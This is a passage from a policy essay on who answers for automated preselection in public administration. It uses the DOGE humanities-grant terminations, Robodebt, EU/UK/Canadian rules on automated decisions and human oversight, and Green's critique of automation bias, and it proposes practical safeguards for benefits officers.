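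Fox copied the answers into his spreadsheets and sent the resulting list to the acting chair, Michael McDonald, without telling him where the explanations came from. McDonald asked him to spare any grant whose explanation showed no connection with DEI, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. Fox had also told McDonald that they were getting pressure "from the top", a claim Cavanaugh later described under oath as a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature, and sent them from an address outside the NEH. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

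Chairs had relied heavily on other people's selections before. One senior official testified that they accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the expert reviews behind them. But those reviewers had read the applications, and the chair could still say no. McDonald read the reasons on DOGE's list and objected to them, but his objection had no effect. He had less real authority than the benefits officer, who can choose between two buttons.

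McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection. She also declared that DOGE officials lacked authority to "identify, select, or direct" them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*. This covers drawing up the list as well as making the final decision, but it rests on the absence of any statute giving DOGE a role in these grants. If McDonald had studied the list and adopted it as his own decision, the recipients would have found it much harder to win on the question of authority. Their constitutional claims would have survived, because those concern the criteria for choosing the grants.

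The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the judge's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them in an official action. On this reasoning, an agency cannot create a responsibility gap by passing on a machine's answer, however unpredictable the machine is.

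The judge permanently barred the terminations. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the government has to rescind its letters but does not have to pay the money immediately. Fox and Cavanaugh had to explain themselves under oath, which few people who set options have to do. But the plaintiffs had sued them only in their official capacities, so the ruling imposed no personal penalty on them.

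The centralised selection helped the recipients. The Authors Guild, a writers' association, had sued in a class action on behalf of all the affected grantees. US courts allow such a suit only if everyone's claim depends on common questions, and the Supreme Court has rejected one where local managers had each used their own discretion. McMahon found that all the terminations came from a single process, so she did not have to examine each grant. An agency that had sent the same list through fifty officials, each free to object, could have argued that the court must examine each official's judgement. Requiring officials to approve a list can therefore make it harder to challenge the people who drew it up.

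In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in a separate case, brought by University of California researchers. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants* reports that the NEH and the National Science Foundation must for now continue funding $59 million in grants. The lower court's ruling concerned viewpoint discrimination and did not settle who may select grants for cancellation.

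### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts without caseworkers deciding each one. Between 2015 and 2019, the government divided recipients' annual income in tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported earning each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 during six months of work, then truthfully reported no earnings during six months on benefits. The calculation would make it look as though she had hidden A$500 a fortnight, and unless she could prove otherwise, the system would raise a debt.

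The scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was not valid. It later repaid about A$750 million and agreed to pay a further A$112 million in a class action settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A royal commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, then investigated how the scheme came about. Since there were no caseworkers to blame for the debts, it concentrated on ministers and senior officials, and its July 2023 report judged many of them by name. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. His department had first advised him that the scheme would need new legislation, and he did not ask why it had dropped this advice.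 Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, did nothing of substance when she learned of information suggesting the scheme was illegal.

With these findings, the commission answered Thompson's questions about what each person contributed and could have known. It could do so largely because officials had left written records, including legal advice from 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlawful. It found out who was responsible even though no one had signed the individual debts. If caseworkers had signed them, the government would have had someone else to blame.

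Personal consequences were still uneven. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them, but only those still in the public service could face penalties such as a fine or demotion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed this decision in February 2025.

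| Case | Who set the options | Who signed | Who answered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | The tax authority's managers and model builders, within a strict statute | Officials who reviewed the selected files | Ministers and senior officials, before parliament; the tax authority, before the privacy regulator | The government resigned; the authority paid fines; no prosecutions |
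| Humanities grants | Two DOGE staff, using keywords, staff ratings and ChatGPT | Nobody at the NEH; DOGE typed the acting chair's name | The government in court, and the two staff under oath | The court annulled the terminations; no personal penalties |
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Nobody, for individual debts | Ministers and senior officials, by name, before a royal commission | Refunds and compensation; adverse findings; penalties for a few serving officials |

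All three cases involved hundreds or thousands of people, large sums and years of press coverage. A benefits office whose software leaves out an option will not get a royal commission, so its applicants need a legal rule that makes the people who set the options answerable in ordinary cases.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law at issue in the Austrian job-seeker case, comes closest to such a rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with them, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or they have explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to exclude delegated autonomy altogether, because an official makes the final decision.

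In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union read the article more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at it. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose which factors it used or their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

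The court reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, which nobody disputed.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan almost every time. The score itself therefore had a significant effect on the applicant.
4. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to give an adequate explanation. The agency would escape because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

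The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Part of the court's reasoning directly addresses the problem of many hands. Each company could truthfully say that the other held what the applicant needed, so the court made the company that had the information answerable for it.

The judgment concerned two private companies, but its reasoning also matters for an agency that runs its own model. Such an agency is legally responsible for both the score and the official's decision, so the applicant already knows whom to ask. But the agency can no longer rely on the official's signature to stay outside Article 22. If its officials draw strongly on the score, the agency needs a statute with suitable safeguards, or another of the exceptions, before it may produce the score.

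The court did not say how strongly a decision-maker must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. The case was easy because the lender's refusals were nearly automatic, but how often officials agree with a score doesn't by itself show how far they rely on it. In the Austrian job-seeker case, the advisers' power to correct the value was enough to keep the system outside Article 22.

It is also doubtful whether the judgment covers the forms of preselection that officials find hardest to notice. The Dutch model sent files to reviewers, who then examined them. A government could argue that selection for a check does not affect a family the way a refused loan does, although under the all-or-nothing rule the check put a year's benefit at risk. When a screen has no part-payment button, the option is missing for every applicant. Nothing has been calculated about the individual applicant, so she may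 have no automated decision to challenge.

Legislators have since begun revising the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal also says that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would make that exception easier to use. This change would help welfare offices less, since they usually rely on a statute rather than a contract. The UK kept the EU regulation after Brexit but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Agencies and companies may generally take such decisions if they provide safeguards, but the limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

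### Ways to avoid answering

Contracts can separate the people who know how a system works from the people who have to defend it. A supplier can state in its terms that the system only informs and that the customer makes every decision, much as SCHUFA argued. The agency may be unable to inspect or change what it has bought, and a refused applicant has no contract with the supplier. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that the public gets only formal answers if it can demand them from the administrator but not from the developer. An agency could avoid this by insisting on the right to inspect the system, alter its options and disclose how it works. It has to do so before it signs, when no applicant has yet been refused and the price is likely to get more attention than these rights.

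Trade secrets have become a weaker defence in Europe. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling applies to decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so an agency that keeps a system outside that article also avoids the full duty to explain.

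In 2017, a US federal court dealt with secrecy in another way. Houston's school district had used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low ratings. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. The judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He reasoned that the company could keep its formula secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. This puts the burden of secrecy on the agency that chose the product, which seems right, since the agency could have bought something else.

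Missing records are harder to overcome, as the humanities case shows. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. None mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT, or identified who had chosen the grants. At that stage Judge McMahon thought the recipients had not shown that they were likely to win their argument that DOGE lacked authority. She later ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the recipients to gather evidence, which produced about 3,700 more documents. On the fuller record, they won that argument. The law and the judge had not changed, so the added records probably changed the result.

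The recipients also asked for sanctions because DOGE staff and McDonald had used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion. The judge refused because the recipients had won without the messages, so the loss had not harmed their case, and because they had not proved that anyone deleted the messages to keep them out of court. Her reasoning follows the federal rules, but it offers little protection to people with less evidence. A claimant who loses for lack of records would have to show how the deletions had harmed the case without knowing what the deleted records contained.

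Configuration changes may leave no record. Even Talbert's test for when such a change needs public notice exempts minor adjustments, though small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Fox asked ChatGPT whether a grant related "at all" to DEI. If he had asked whether DEI was a grant's main purpose, ChatGPT would probably have returned a much shorter list. One person made that choice in a few seconds, and it affected more people than most officials' decisions do in a year.

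The court knows what Fox typed only because he kept his spreadsheets and the recipients obtained them. An agency could preserve such evidence routinely by recording every change to a prompt, threshold or menu, with the date, the reason and the approver's name. The benefits officer still could not explain why she has only two buttons, but a tribunal could use the record to identify the person to ask.

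## Whether oversight rules can give officials back a real choice

A record of who left a button out of the software helps a tribunal only after someone has lost a payment. Lawmakers have also tried to protect officials' judgement in advance by requiring human oversight of the systems that advise them. The EU, the UK and Canada have different requirements, so the same office could meet one set and fail another.

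Suppose the benefits agency buys a new system that gives each officer 60 applications a day, ranked by how likely the applicant is to qualify. A working day of 7.5 hours leaves 7.5 minutes for each file, but reading one properly takes 20 minutes. The officer reads the top 20 files properly, which uses 400 of her 450 minutes and leaves 75 seconds for each of the other 40. Her screen still offers only "pay" and "refuse", and she refuses nearly all of those 40.

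### The EU's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

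These duties would help the officer somewhat, since her managers would have to train her and let her depart from the ranking. But neither article mentions time, unless "support" includes it. Neither requires the screen to offer every lawful outcome, so she could correct a wrongful refusal only by paying in full.

Article 6(3) may matter more for delegated autonomy, because it exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk. An exempt system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, and it must do one of four limited kinds of work. One of these is "a preparatory task to an assessment", which could describe much preselection. But a system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating things like their economic situation or reliability, is always high-risk. The ranking does this, so its vendor could not use the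 exemption.

A tool that summarises files might qualify more easily. The Act's preamble lists searching, file handling and translation as examples of preparatory work, and a vendor could argue that condensing an interview transcript does not evaluate anyone. The vendor makes this assessment itself and must document it. Yet a summary that omits a threat can change the outcome of an asylum claim without evaluating the applicant. The missing part-payment button probably falls outside the Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

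None of the high-risk duties would protect the officer's applicants today, because the EU has postponed those duties for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

In the UK, the result depends on what the officer does with each file. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. A minister can also specify what counts as meaningful involvement, if Parliament approves. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

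The same Act sets a lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. All 60 of the benefits officer's decisions would meet that standard.

The general test is stricter, at least as the regulator reads it. In draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists five things a human should do or have:

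- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks still have no meaningful human involvement. The draft also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

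A recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* closely resembles the officer's day. A manager concentrates on the candidates that a tool has marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. By the same reasoning, the officer is meaningfully involved in her first 20 decisions but probably not in most of the other 40.

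The agency could give the officer enough time to read every file, and the rules on automated decisions would then stop applying. Or it could let her keep glancing at the bottom 40, as long as it tells those applicants about the automated decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Reading all 60 files properly would take 1,200 minutes, the work of nearly three officers, so the second option will look much cheaper.

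Even when the rules on automated decisions do not apply, a public body may have other duties of review and transparency, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report written with the law firm Shoosmiths.

The ICO's draft guidance has a gap for decisions based on fixed rules. Designing a system does not count as human involvement, because the design work happens long before anyone decides a particular case. But when software applies a simple rule that people have set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO treats the decision as made by those people. A refusal based on a $1,000 savings limit might therefore fall outside the safeguards for automated decisions, even though no official had looked at the applicant's circumstances.

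This guidance was probably still a draft in November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the regulator had planned to publish a final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

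### Canada's wider definition

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments' use of technology that either assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign the decision. Before using a system, the department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

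*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the 2021 version of the directive, which the government has since amended. Under that version, decisions at the two highest levels need "specific human intervention points" and a human must make the final decision. The officer's 75-second refusals would probably comply with the 2021 wording, because she makes the final decision in every case. The directive covers more systems than the UK test but requires less scrutiny of what the human does.

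The table shows how all three apply to the officer's 60 files, assuming that a Canadian department would rate the system at one of the two highest levels.

| | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | UK rules on automated decisions | Canada's directive, 2021 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files covered | All 60 | Probably most of the 40 she only glances at | All 60 |
| Main demand | Trained overseers who can depart from the output | Information, and a chance to comment, contest and obtain human intervention | A published impact assessment and a human final decision |
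| Effect of reading every file properly | The duties continue | The rules stop applying | The duties continue |
| Part payment restored | No | No | No |

Because a department has to publish the impact assessment, someone might still notice that the option of part payment is missing. But the officer's power to make the final decision does not itself restore that option.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

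Green argues that rules like these require people to do something they mostly cannot. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and related papers on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. In his view, research supports none of these approaches as a reliable protection.

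His evidence against the "solely" rules is mostly about their scope. The rules change little in courts and child welfare, where a human normally signs the decision already, and elsewhere they give agencies a reason to add a token reviewer. His evidence against the other two approaches comes from studies in which people followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining an algorithm's advice did not generally help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

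Training has similar limits. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people received training and explicit instructions to check the system. If this holds for benefits officers, the AI Act's requirement that they can "remain aware" of the bias will do little to protect applicants. He also finds it odd to adopt a system because it predicts better than officials, then ask the same officials to catch its mistakes.

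In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The participants were not public officials, but they had professional experience that many participants in earlier experiments lacked.

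Green's first argument is too strong if it means that people can never provide useful oversight. He mentions that staff in Allegheny County resisted many of their tool's errors, and a later trial in Colorado found signs of benefit when social workers saw a score. In both places, staff knew relevant things that the tool did not. None of the three legal tests requires an agency to show that its officers have such information.

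Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable and shift blame to the people who use them. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But as Green points out, a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

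In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen to buy the system.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that such rules assume a person's formal presence is enough for accountability. Courts can accept this assumption more easily than citizens can, and there is some evidence that the public has some reservations about government AI.

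Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment in the UK. Participants read about tax administration, welfare benefits or bail assessments handled by either people or AI-enabled systems. Some versions stressed efficiency. Others stressed that the AI's decisions were hard for anyone to understand, that the government could not easily stop using it, or that citizens could not easily challenge it. The efficiency versions raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. The versions that stressed these problems sharply lowered both.

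Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success" because early gains may encourage governments to rely on AI until people notice what they have given up. The experiment cannot show whether this happens over time, because it measured reactions to short descriptions. But it suggests that an agency should not treat citizens' satisfaction with a faster service as proof that they feel in control of it. People's sense of control also doesn't show how much control an official has.

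### Testing the overseer as well as the tool

Green wants agencies to keep a human in the decision and to justify an algorithm in a written report before they use it. The report would have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. The case for using one is weaker the more the decision requires individual judgement and the less reliable the algorithm is. The report would also have to show that the officials who will use the algorithm can oversee it and make better decisions with it.

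To answer the second, developers would run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the tool with practitioners. The agency would adopt the tool only if the results showed that oversight worked, and would keep monitoring it. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

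A short experiment might give too favourable a result. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece that draws on his own research, Spatola (2026) reports that systems which give people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong answers, that reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

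The benefits agency could test whether officers catch errors by occasionally adding a past file with a ranking it knows is wrong to an officer's queue, both in the first week and six months after launch. It would have to ensure that no applicant received a decision based on the test. If officers caught most of the planted errors at first but few later, the agency would know that their original training was not enough.

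Such tests cost money, and a small agency may not process enough cases to learn much from them. Several agencies that use the same product could share a trial, although local workloads and supervisors might still change the result. Green's proposal would also delay the adoption of good tools, which would hurt people waiting for payments. The delay would do much less harm at an agency that is choosing between vendors than at one with a backlog and a tested tool ready to use.

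### Changes to the officer's day

An agency can also change how officers work with a system it already has. Most of these changes take up some of the 7.5 minutes per file.

An agency could ask an officer to record her own view before she sees the system's. This makes her form one, and it lets the agency measure how often officials would have agreed with the computer anyway, which the Polish and Spanish override counts leave out. Green cites experiments in which such prompts improved people's use of algorithmic advice. But Dutch police officers preferred advice that confirmed their own view, which suggests that an officer who has put hers in writing may dismiss a correct warning. The agency also has to hide the ranking, because she will not judge a file independently if she knows the system ranked it 58th.

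If recording a first view takes five extra minutes per file, doing so for all 60 files takes five hours, or two-thirds of the day. Doing it for six randomly chosen files takes half an hour. The sample would still let the agency estimate agreement over several weeks, but it would not help the other 54 applicants.

A simpler rule is to make accepting a recommendation as much work as rejecting it. When only rejections require a typed reason, officials have an incentive to accept, and this rule removes it. But writing a one-minute note on every file would take an hour a day. Ready-made reasons would be quicker, but an officer can insert one after barely reading the file, as she could with Chinook.

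There is little direct evidence on how much officials' decisions would change if accepting an algorithm's recommendation took as much effort as overriding it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

Sending officers a random sample of the files a system has left out shows them cases they would not otherwise see. The 500 extra checks in the earlier example of 10,000 claims would take one officer a little over eight working days at 7.5 minutes each, or about 22 at 20 minutes. The case for doing this rests on ordinary sampling principles, not on experiments with officials, and is strong wherever a mistake leaves people without money. Under the UK draft, though, checking a sample would not make the unchecked decisions any less automated.

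Logging is the change that adds the least work for the officer, since software can record most of what she does. Green recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. The log should also include acceptances, changes to the answers entered and the time spent on each file. Otherwise, it would not show that Polish clerks picked an answer to get the group they wanted, or that the bottom 40 files received 75 seconds each. Much of the work comes later, when somebody has to read the logs. Officers may also override less if they think a supervisor will use the records against them.

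The agency can also name an owner for each threshold, with the power to change it. The Canadian directive goes partway by making a senior official responsible for each system's compliance. Naming an owner takes little effort, and it tells an officer who repeatedly sees the same mistake where to report it. The evidence comes from cases rather than experiments. In the dispute over the humanities grants, it took a lawsuit and thousands of documents to establish who had chosen the grants. Naming an owner who has no budget or authority over the vendor would only shift the blame to someone more senior.

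### Getting part payment back

None of the first four changes would let the officer make a part payment. An early record of her own view, equal effort and better logs can improve her choice between "pay" and "refuse". Random samples would give her some of the files that selection had removed, but she would still have only those two options. An owner could have a part-payment button added if someone reported that it was missing.

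The most direct remedy is a third button, "another outcome", with a text box where the official can enter any lawful decision and a colleague who has to carry it out. If part payment is right in 5% of cases, she would use the button for about three of her 60 files a day. At 15 minutes each, her colleague would spend 45 minutes on them, and the agency would soon have a count of how often its menu lacks the right outcome. She would still need time to notice that neither standard answer fits. The agency could help by listing, beside the button, all the outcomes the statute allows.

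This works because the statute already gives her the power to pay in part. The Australian aged-care delegate has no such power over home support levels, so a text box would not help her. She needs the change in the law that the Ombudsman and the Senate committee have asked for.
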